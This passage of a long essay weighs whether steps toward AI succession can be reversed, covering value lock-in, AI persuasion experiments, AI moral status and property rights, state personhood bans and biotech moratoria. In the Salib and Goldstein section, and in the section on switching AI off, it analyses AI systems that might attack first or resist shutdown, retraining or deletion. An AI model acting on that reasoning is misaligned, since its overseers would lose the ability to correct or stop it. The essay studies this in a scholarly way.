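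Drift can also lead to lock-in. In a model by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, people estimate some quantity from their own observations and from an AI system's summary of what everyone believes. They treat the summary as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI system then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on. The group never settles on the truth if

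$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Here $N-1$ is the number of people, $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI system gives each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each person gives the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting a belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the system learns independently of its users, both of which would move the group's beliefs back towards the truth.

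Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower. This is weak evidence for the feedback loop, because variety increased in other cases and a new version might also have attracted different users.

### How AI could fix values in place

No ruler has managed to fix a society's values permanently. Rulers die, foreigners invade, soldiers rebel and new technologies disrupt the existing order. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to remove all these causes of change.

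An institution would first need to preserve its goals. Unlike the people who wrote the Bible, a stored AI mind could answer questions about new technologies for as long as its files survived. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of corruption per century, and the institution goes by the majority of its copies. With three copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about 1 in 80 million, and it stays that low if the institution repairs bad copies every century.

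The institution would then have to keep acting on those goals. AI systems that learn from experience might drift from them, so it could restart an original copy whenever a hard case came up, or let many copies vote. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy to keep out ideas that might change its goals. Finally, it would need enough power to stop anyone from building a rival, which could come from an army of loyal machines that would not rebel.

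Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though they argue only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. The least certain step in their argument is keeping AI systems faithful to chosen goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They also cite an estimate that ending ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years, so immortality alone would not lock in much.

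In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes ways to lock in values that need little force. A ruler who could design the next generation would not have to watch it, because its members would sincerely support him. People might also edit their own minds. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, or give himself a desire to obey his teacher and a desire to keep that desire. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may depend on new generations who don't simply inherit their parents' views, and designing them could end that progress.

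He also thinks lock-in could begin long before anyone had the technology to make it permanent. A government secure for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power declines. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and will eventually lose power. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power.

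*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* accepts that events this century could have very lasting effects, but says MacAskill hasn't shown whether those effects would be good or bad, since immortal people, for example, might learn from their mistakes. A commenter on MacAskill's summary of the essay argued that no single culture could last across many star systems, because messages between them would take too long. However, colonies that each carried the same stored AI mind would not need messages to stay alike. Lock-in would also matter for a moratorium even if it lasted only a few centuries, because nobody alive when it began would live to see it end.

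### What AI has done to opinions so far

AI systems can already change people's opinions in a few minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain and 19 AI models. The most persuasive standard model moved people's agreement with a political statement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. After a month, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained.

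*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts, including four world debating champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as debaters who had practised against it, its lead over them disappeared, so it seems to have won mainly by making more claims. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

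Three of the 2026 studies checked whether the effects lasted:

| What AI tried to change | Effect straight afterward | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policies | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after about 10 months |
| Donations from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Moral ratings out of 9, towards leniency | 0.50 lower | 0.67 lower after two weeks |
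| Moral ratings out of 9, towards strictness | 1.25 higher | 1.48 higher after two weeks |
| Intellectual humility | 0.41 standard deviations higher | Unchanged after two weeks |

The results for opinions and donations come from the comparison with human experts. Those for moral ratings come from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the study that comes closest to measuring values. Its 53 participants rated acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency with people who had rated the act above the midpoint of the scale, and for strictness with those who had rated it below. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests they didn't notice its influence.

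Very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, with or without a chatbot. The comparison scenarios are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the change in ratings, but the study is small, and the chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts.

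AI can also make people more open to changing their minds. The last row of the table comes from *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people. A rule against AI changing people's attitudes would also forbid this kind of change.

Changing an opinion is also different from changing what someone does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

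The effects in these experiments fall well short of a change in values. A value affects many decisions over many years, including costly ones, while most of these studies measured answers to one question after one conversation. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, 40% of any shift survives each month, and she has one such conversation a month. If the effects add up, the total shift just after each conversation will level off at almost 17 points. But they may not add up, because later conversations would repeat familiar arguments and other people would argue the opposite.

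Influence may be harder to notice when AI is only helping someone write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about public issues while an AI system suggested how to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the system's bias. According to Neuroscience News, the participants were unaware of the shift, and telling them about the bias before or after the task did not reduce it.

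AI also makes people's writing more alike. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use AI. Heavy users were nearly 70% more likely to take no side. But they had chosen to rely on AI, and people without a strong opinion may be more willing to let it write for them.

Their second test avoids that problem. They gave three AI models 86 student essays from 2021 and the expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small, varied revisions, while the models made larger ones that all moved in a similar direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models changed what some essays meant. By contrast, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises a study of 880,000 texts which found that the core content stayed the same while the style became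 more uniform. The effect on meaning may therefore depend on how people use AI. Even where AI changes the meaning of a student's essay, the student's own beliefs may stay the same.

### Schools, newspapers and markets

Parents, schools, newspapers and advertisers have always changed what people value, usually without asking permission. Most people today are glad that their ancestors' views on slavery did not survive. If a teacher or a novelist may change someone's values, it is hard to see why an AI system should never do so.

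One difference is the number of independent influences. Suppose 10,000 teachers each have a random slant, typically of 10 points in either direction. Their slants largely cancel out, leaving an average of about 0.1 points. If three AI models with slants of the same size replaced them, the average would typically be about 6 points. Using many AI models with different slants would reduce this problem, but only if they weren't all trained on much the same text.

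Some older influences on values were just as concentrated and far more brutal. MacAskill writes that a thirteenth-century crusade killed about 200,000 people to stamp out Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France, and that the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. People could deliberately destroy values long before AI existed. This history supports rules against concentrated or permanent control of values, whoever exercises it, but not a rule against all influence by AI.

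### Three tests for an objectionable change

A drafter could object to a change in values because people's earlier selves would not have endorsed the process, because the change prevents further change, or because one party directs it. The table shows which of these objections apply to each of five cases.

| Change | Would earlier selves reject the process? | Does it close off further change? | Does one party direct it? |
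|---|---|---|---|
| A state teaches all children religious tolerance | They had no view yet | No | Yes |
| A writing assistant has a hidden political slant | Probably | No | Yes |
| A believer makes his own faith unshakeable | No | Yes | Only he does |
| AI users' opinions slowly converge | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| A ruler designs citizens who can't want another ruler | They had no earlier selves | Yes | Yes |

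It is better to ask whether people would accept the way their values change than whether they would accept the result. A slaveholder in 1800 would have hated the thought of becoming an abolitionist, but he might have accepted that a fair argument could change his mind. This test also separates adaptive preferences from deliberate change, such as a smoker training herself to dislike cigarettes. But it doesn't resolve the case of children. A long series of small changes can also pass the test, because each new self may endorse the next step even though the first would have rejected the whole series. Paul's problem also remains, since people may be unable to judge a process they have never experienced.

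The easiest test to apply is whether someone directed the change in values, because investigators can find out who wrote an AI system's instructions. But state schools and public health campaigns would fail this test, and it would not detect any drift, in which values change without anyone directing them.

For a moratorium, the most important test of a change in values is whether it leaves room for further change, because a society that can still change its mind can correct its mistakes. This test permits schools and ordinary persuasion but forbids the ruler's designed citizens. Some stability is still desirable. People may want to entrench basic rights, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society may need some permanent rules to stop anyone from locking in bad values. They suggest an institution that can change only through processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

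AI can also keep people's values from changing without anyone intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a "trust trap", in which an AI assistant learns a user's preferences so well that she relies on it more and more. Each piece of advice is what she wanted, but the advice keeps drawing her back to the preferences she had when the assistant learned them.

### Rules that leave room for moral progress

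A moratorium that froze values would preserve today's moral errors, as one in 1700 would have preserved slavery. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as saying that removing the risk of lock-in altogether is better than locking in open-minded values. A moratorium could therefore protect people's ability to revise their values without protecting any particular values.

One rule could forbid anyone to put an AI system in charge of enforcing a constitution or treaty that people cannot amend without the system's consent. Permission for an AI system to enforce a constitution or treaty could also expire after ten years unless people renewed it for another ten. A second rule could forbid anyone to create minds that cannot reconsider their loyalties, whether by training AI systems or by altering human embryos. This rule would need an exception for some safety features, since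 developers may have good reasons to stop an AI system from reconsidering whether it should accept shutdown.

Developers of widely used AI systems could also be barred from secretly instructing them to change users' opinions. A warning label would probably not be enough, given the results with writing assistants. Auditors could instead repeat those experiments on each new model to measure whether it pushes users' opinions in the same direction. They would also find unintended slants, which a ban on secret instructions would miss.

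None of these rules would stop slow drift, because nobody carries it out. Researchers could at least try to detect it by following groups of people who use little or no AI and comparing their values with everyone else's. A growing gap would suggest that AI was changing people's values, but it wouldn't show which group had the better values, and each group would probably prefer its own. Volunteers might also be hard to find, and they might differ from other people from the start.

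Drift is a particular problem for the long reflection, which might last thousands of years. If AI systems helped with the thinking throughout, they would also help form the values of the people who finally decided about succession. Limits on AI's influence would therefore have to apply from the start of the reflection, long before anyone proposed a handover.

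## Creating AI systems that have claims of their own

Even if people still have the skills and the desire to reverse a step toward AI succession, doing so might wrong the AI systems it created. Suppose a company runs a million AI companions, and its engineers report that the launch is easy to reverse because they can switch them all off in a minute. If each companion has interests of its own, switching them off may be closer to killing a million beings than to closing a website. If the law lets the companions own property and sue, the company may also have to win in court before it can shut them down.

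The earlier definition of an irreversible step sets a limit on the cost of reversal, and that cost can include harm to the AI systems themselves. The argument that creating such systems commits people runs as follows:

1. Some AI systems could have interests that matter morally.
2. Deleting a system of this kind harms it, and normally wrongs it.
3. Developers can make billions of copies, and each may be a separate being.
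4. Returning to a world without these systems could therefore be a grave wrong, even if the off switch works perfectly.

### Whether deleting an AI could wrong it

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) use an argument they first made in 2015 to defend the claim that AI systems could have interests. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. Some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve the same consideration. A critic has to show that being made of silicon, or being designed, is a relevant difference.

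The argument is about possible systems, which may be nothing like existing ones. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade was 25% to 30%. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) places the burden of proof on those who say AI can suffer, and warns that treating AI systems as moral patients could paralyse important systems and shift liability away from people.

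That may be a sensible way to treat today's chatbots, but it doesn't remove the problem for a moratorium. If a company creates a billion copies and good evidence emerges five years later that they have interests, the copies will already exist. A step can become morally irreversible long after people take it, because they learn something about what they made.

Developers might try to build systems that can't suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that suffering requires consciousness, a self-model, negative feelings and "transparency", which roughly means that the system can't recognize those feelings as its own representations. On this view, reliably blocking any one of these would prevent suffering. But a conscious system that couldn't suffer might still be able to flourish, and deleting it would end its flourishing.

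Bradley and Saad, in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), imagine a company that creates an AI person called Emma and deletes many copies of her while trying to give her the right goals. Common-sense morality allows killing in self-defence, but Emma poses no immediate and significant threat. Death might be worse for her than for a human, since she could have lived indefinitely. But that depends on what would otherwise have happened to her. If the company was going to stop running Emma next spring anyway, deleting her now deprives her of only a few months of life.

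The number of beings at stake depends on what counts as one being. Suppose a company runs one file of weights on 10,000 servers, each handling 50 conversations at a time. That could be one being, 10,000 or 500,000. If every conversation is a separate being, users already end enormous numbers of them by closing chat windows, and switching off the servers would add little to the harm.

Copies of one model probably share the same moral status. If there is a 1% chance that the model has interests, deleting a billion copies harms 10 million beings on average. But that average combines a 99% chance of harming nobody with a 1% chance of harming a billion, and people may reasonably disagree about how much weight to give a small chance of such great harm.

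### Switching off without deleting

The argument is weakest where it treats switching a system off as deleting it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that operators can save an AI system's data and start it again later, which they can't do with a human. A temporary suspension that is enough to prevent extreme harm to people can be proportionate even if AI systems have rights. A system also has less reason to resist suspension than deletion, as long as it believes the operators will restart it.

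Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It says this is partly to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes it as the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model about its own retirement.

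Saving a model's weights may not be enough to preserve an individual AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that with a fixed model, everything particular to someone's AI companion is in its chat records. Saving those records would be cheap, since at one megabyte each, the records of a billion companions would fit on fifty 20-terabyte drives. But if each companion kept learning and so had its own two-terabyte set of weights, saving a billion of them would take 100 million of the same drives.

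Storage would therefore let people who regretted a handover suspend the AI systems and take back control without destroying anyone, so creating the systems need not commit people to leaving them in power. People would still have to maintain an archive and decide whom to wake. A suspension that never ended would also deprive a system of as much as deletion would, and a dangerous system could be stolen from storage.

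### Proposals not to create such systems

In *Artificial suffering*, Metzinger (2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He feared that suffering could increase enormously before anyone understood it, because computers can copy conscious systems and run them fast. He proposed refining the ban step by step as evidence came in.

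The word "knowingly" weakens the rule, because a developer who never investigates whether its systems are conscious never knowingly risks making them so. The rule could therefore penalize developers who investigate and exempt those who create conscious systems by accident. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) also notes that nobody can guarantee that systems of uncertain status won't arise.

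In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Butlin and Lappas accept that research on consciousness could help people who want to build conscious machines, but argue that it could also show companies how to avoid building them or how to reduce suffering in those that exist. Krzanowski goes further in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), arguing that Metzinger's case for a moratorium makes a category error. If Krzanowski is right, the moratorium would block research for 29 years without protecting anyone.

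Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a design rule instead of a fixed period: avoid creating AI systems whose moral status is unclear. They also thought that people might owe more to the AI systems they create than to human strangers, as parents owe more to their children. If so, a developer that left its systems to fend for themselves would not be meeting its duties.

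They want to avoid unclear cases because both possible mistakes are serious. People who wrongly deny that a system has rights may enslave or kill it, and people who wrongly grant it rights may sacrifice human interests for nothing. *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe* (Blog of the APA, 2023) gives the example of two kinds of AI system, A and B. Reasonable people might think that both deserve rights, neither does, only A does, or only B does. Any policy would look like a grave error to three of these four groups.

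Taken strictly, this advice could forbid every highly capable AI system. Some experts think consciousness requires biology and others think the right computation is enough, so they may disagree about all such systems, however developers design them. Schwitzgebel, in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2023), allows for versions of different strengths and worries most about systems that some well-informed experts rank with humans and others rank far below. A moratorium could cover only those systems, but someone would have to decide which experts count.

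### The case for letting AI own property

The law can give claims even to systems that feel nothing, as it does to companies. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, because this would make humans safer.

AI systems now belong to the companies that make them, and a company will want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and so do people who expect it to attack. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 out of 100 to each side. The table adds illustrative values for a surprise attack and for trade.

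| One side's choice | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 50 | 10 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 100 | 10 |
| Attack | 70 | 40 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. With trade, peace is the better choice if the other side is more than 50% likely to keep the peace. Contracts make trade possible by letting each side rely on the other to pay. A contract not to go to war would be useless because nobody would be left to sue after a war.

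Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would do much less, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because it would benefit AI systems only by making humans worse off.

They accept that trade would not restrain a system powerful enough to attack with almost no loss to itself. Owning property could also help a weaker system become that powerful, so they would attach duties to its rights, such as not buying weapons or improving its own abilities without human oversight.

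They want humans to grant these rights early, before AI systems become dangerous, to show that humans mean to cooperate. The strongest objection they find is that this might create a point of no return. They answer that people would need to withdraw the rights only after AI systems had done something frightening, and that people would then unite to do so. They add that overriding rights has lower moral stakes when the rights were granted for human safety.

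This answer works better for a failed uprising than for a slow loss of influence, which might never produce a frightening event. The point about moral stakes also assumes that the AI systems have no moral claims, and people may not know whether that is true. Using rights to reassure AI systems creates a tension, because a system has less reason to trust humans if they can easily withdraw its rights, but granting rights that are hard to withdraw is the kind of commitment a moratorium is meant to prevent. Conditional rights, which a system loses only by breaking specified rules, might ease the tension, but humans would still have to convince the system that they would follow those rules too.

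### State laws that bar AI personhood

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills against AI personhood in 12 states since 2022, including four that became law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to AI, land, weather or astronomical objects, among other things. Tennessee enacted its law in April 2026, after votes that the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists as 93–2 and 26–6.

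Other states have gone more slowly. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law. Its sponsor said he plans to bring back some of his ideas (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). An Ohio bill would declare that no AI system is conscious, but Trau reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules before the end of the year (*Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would ensure AI isn't considered a person and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

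Sponsors have cited religion as well as liability. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office.

Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood block one route to irreversible commitment, but according to AI Frontiers, the laws in force don't address whether a non-person can run a corporation, which is already a legal person. An AI system might therefore control property and sign contracts through a company without becoming a legal person itself. Some newer bills would close part of this gap by barring AI systems from holding corporate office.

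The bans on AI personhood could also become hard to reverse. The Regulatory Review finds that none of them has an expiry date or a scientific review. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by majority vote, but habits formed under it may last longer. A 1996 American law barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using funds to promote gun control. It did not forbid research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. A ban that expired after ten years unless renewed would carry less of this risk. But no statute can settle whether an AI system has moral claims, so deleting one could be wrong even if a ban makes it lawful.

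### Taking rights back

Patchy evidence suggests that how hard it is to withdraw rights depends more on the holder's power than on the merit of the claim. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and three months later a state legislator introduced a bill against such rights. Debele, in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Florida, Ohio and Idaho have stopped local governments from granting similar rights. A river has no money or votes, though it may have human allies. The Nonhuman Rights Project challenges Utah's ban as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), and the case was still pending in June 2026.

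History includes worse examples. After Reconstruction, Southern states took the vote from most Black citizens for generations, although the US Constitution protected it. Yet when Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid slave owners £20 million for people they should never have been able to own.

Property rights for AI systems might be easy to withdraw at first, like the river's rights, and harder to withdraw later, like the slave owners'. A system that has just gained the right to make contracts has no savings and few business partners. Twenty years later, it might employ lawyers and owe money to pension funds, so many humans would lose money if a court cancelled its rights. The rights would therefore be easiest to withdraw early on, before people had learned much about whether granting them was a mistake.

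Giving AI systems the vote could become irreversible almost at once. Suppose a country with 50 million human voters gave each copy of an AI system a vote, and a company then started 60 million copies. Humans could no longer repeal the law unless some of the copies agreed. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, raise a wider version of this problem, in which mass-produced minds have far stronger claims to resources and influence than any human.

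### How a cheap launch can commit people

A company that launches a million AI companions with lasting memories might spend little and attract far less attention than a parliament that gives an AI system a vote for one year. If the companions turn out to have interests, the launch would be harder to undo than the vote. Even if they don't, undoing it may harm the people who use them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes that retiring a model can feel to its users like the death of a loved one.

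The earlier formula for the irreversibility premium can include this risk. With the same odds as in the earlier example, the premium is one fortieth of the cost of reversal. Suppose switching the systems off costs 2 units, plus 200 units of moral harm if they have interests, and there is a 10% chance that they do. The expected cost of reversal is then 22 units instead of 2, so the premium rises from 0.05 to 0.55. If saving the systems' data cut the moral harm from 200 units to 20, the premium would be 0.1.

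The moral harm of 200 units is a guess, but the comparison suggests rules that don't depend on settling what consciousness is. A moratorium could require developers to save each system's weights and records before switching it off, and limit the number of lasting individuals they create until people know more. Legislators could grant contract rights for a few years at a time, cap how much an AI system may own, and withhold the vote. These rules would have to apply before launch and specify who takes over the archive if a developer goes bankrupt.

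## Moratoria on heritable and self-propagating technologies

Since 1974, biologists have several times asked one another not to take a step they thought nobody could undo. Their reasons resemble the case for a succession moratorium, because living things reproduce and a mistake can outlast the people who made it, as copies of an AI system could. Four of these episodes are useful precedents: recombinant DNA, heritable editing of human embryos, gene drives and mirror bacteria. They differ in where the line was drawn, why people thought the step irreversible, whom the rule bound, and what ended or weakened the rule.

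### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA in bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to give this bacterium DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might colonise a laboratory worker and spread from there, so Berg postponed the experiment.

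In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied until the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975.

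The roughly 140 scientists at Asilomar replaced the pause with graded containment. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with precautions, such as sealed cabinets or bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976. For one class of weakened bacteria, the guidelines required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so even this standard would allow 10,000 survivors from a one-litre spill, which is why the scientists also wanted physical barriers. In terms of the earlier model of recall, weakening the bacteria made each lineage likely to die out,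 and the barriers limited how many lineages escaped.

Anyone who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, while companies followed them voluntarily. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for some months until a panel of residents recommended letting it resume under conditions. The organisers of Asilomar had left weapons off the agenda, and the rules did not apply to the Soviet Union, which was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

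NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Scientists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Some of the evidence came from an experiment of the kind people had feared, in which researchers working under maximum containment put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The experiment was an example of the dependent learning that Fisher and Hanemann described, and it was small enough to reverse.

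Commercial interest grew over the same years. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. It is hard to say how much this hastened the relaxation of the rules, but the safety evidence also supported relaxing them, so nobody had to choose between safety and commercial interest.

### Heritable human genome editing

Doctors can treat sickle cell disease by editing genes in a patient's blood cells. Regulators have approved this use of somatic editing, which makes changes that the patient's children don't inherit. Heritable editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person carries the change in nearly every cell and can pass it on. Bans usually apply to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Many countries allow some editing of embryos in the laboratory, subject to limits such as the rule against growing them beyond 14 days.

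A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly permitted it.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, although scientists at an international summit in 2015 had called such a step irresponsible. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, but did not reproduce the natural variant known to give resistance. A third child with edited genes was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, which may deter others but came too late to prevent these births.

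A heritable edit can die out, although people usually call heritable editing irreversible because it affects all later generations. Suppose a woman carries one edited copy of a gene, she and all her descendants have two children each, and each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting the edit. There is a 25% chance that neither of her children inherits it and a 60% chance that it has disappeared within five generations. Carriers could also test embryos and choose those without it.

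Nobody can deliberately remove a heritable edit from a population without interfering in people's decisions about having children, or give an edited child the body she would otherwise have had. Heritable editing therefore has more in common with creating AI systems that have claims of their own than with releasing a worm, because the step can be morally irreversible even if the technology never spreads.

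In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Paul Berg and 15 others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical uses of heritable human genome editing. They proposed that all countries ban such uses for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion for perhaps two years, and found broad agreement among its people. Other scientists, including Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium.

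No such treaty followed. In May 2025, three organisations representing cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members mostly work on somatic treatments and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies frightened patients and regulators, so in this case they had a commercial reason to support it.

By late 2025, at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were pursuing embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would not proceed to a pregnancy unless research showed the method to be safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was looking at places where the work would be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. American law bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application for a trial of embryo editing, but the restriction does not apply abroad and Congress has to renew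 it every year.

### Gene drives

An ordinary gene carried on one of a pair of chromosomes has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA with a higher chance. In the most studied design, it contains instructions for an enzyme that cuts the matching place on the other chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so an animal that inherited one copy passes the drive to nearly all its offspring. Researchers hope to use gene drives to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, or to reduce their numbers.

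Suppose the copying always works, carriers are as healthy as other animals, and mating is random. An animal is then unmodified only if both its parents were. If $u_n$ is the unmodified share after $n$ generations,

$$u_{n+1} = u_n^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u_n = u_0^{\,2^n}$$

If 1% of the population carries the drive at the start, $u_0$ is 0.99.

| Generation | Share carrying the drive |
|---|---|
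| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 27.5% |
| 7 | 72.4% |
| 8 | 92.4% |
| 9 | 99.4% |

The drive seems to spread very little in the first few generations. After three generations, fewer than one animal in twelve would carry it, but six generations later nearly all of them would.

A smaller release would only slightly delay the drive's spread. If 0.01% of the population carried the drive at first, it would still pass 99% in 16 generations, just seven more than if the release were a hundred times larger. Even one escaped animal could be enough. In a stable population, animals leave two offspring each on average. If the number varies at random around that average and every offspring of a carrier inherits the drive, a single carrier's lineage has only about a 20% chance of dying out.

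Natural selection would not necessarily remove a harmful drive either. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which copying works and $s$ the share of offspring that carriers lose because of the drive. While carriers are rare, their number multiplies in each generation by

$$(1+c)(1-s)$$

With copying that works 90% of the time, the drive spreads even if it costs carriers up to 47% of their offspring.

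Drives spread less easily in real populations. Animals do not mate at random across a continent, and cells sometimes repair the cut without copying the drive, leaving a changed sequence that the drive can no longer cut. This resistance can spread and halt the drive, as it did in an early experiment with caged mosquitoes at Imperial College London. The same laboratory then aimed a drive at a gene that tolerates few changes, and in 2018 reported that the drive had wiped out two caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. Progress varies by use. Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026), written by supporters of the technology, describes drives against invasive species as still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

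### Drives that should fade

Researchers have designed gene drives that they hope people could limit or reverse. One design, the daisy chain, splits the drive into parts. The first part helps the second to spread and the second helps the third, but nothing helps the first, so the drive should eventually stop spreading.

The temporary drive runs out faster the more its first part reduces its carriers' offspring. If carriers have 10% fewer offspring, about 12% of that part's original share is left after 20 generations. If the part has no effect on offspring numbers, selection does not remove it. A rare rearrangement of the DNA could also let one part copy itself, which would make the drive permanent. Designers can make this less likely, but measuring how often it happens would require a very large population, and by then the drive would already be in the wild.

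Another design spreads only above a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the drive has reached 90% of a million insects, releasing a little over 800,000 ordinary insects would push it below half, after which it should decline by itself. This is the same hysteresis as in the murky lake, but here the way to reverse the change is known and its cost could be budgeted. The estimate assumes that the released insects mix with the rest and that the threshold in the field matches the one in the model.

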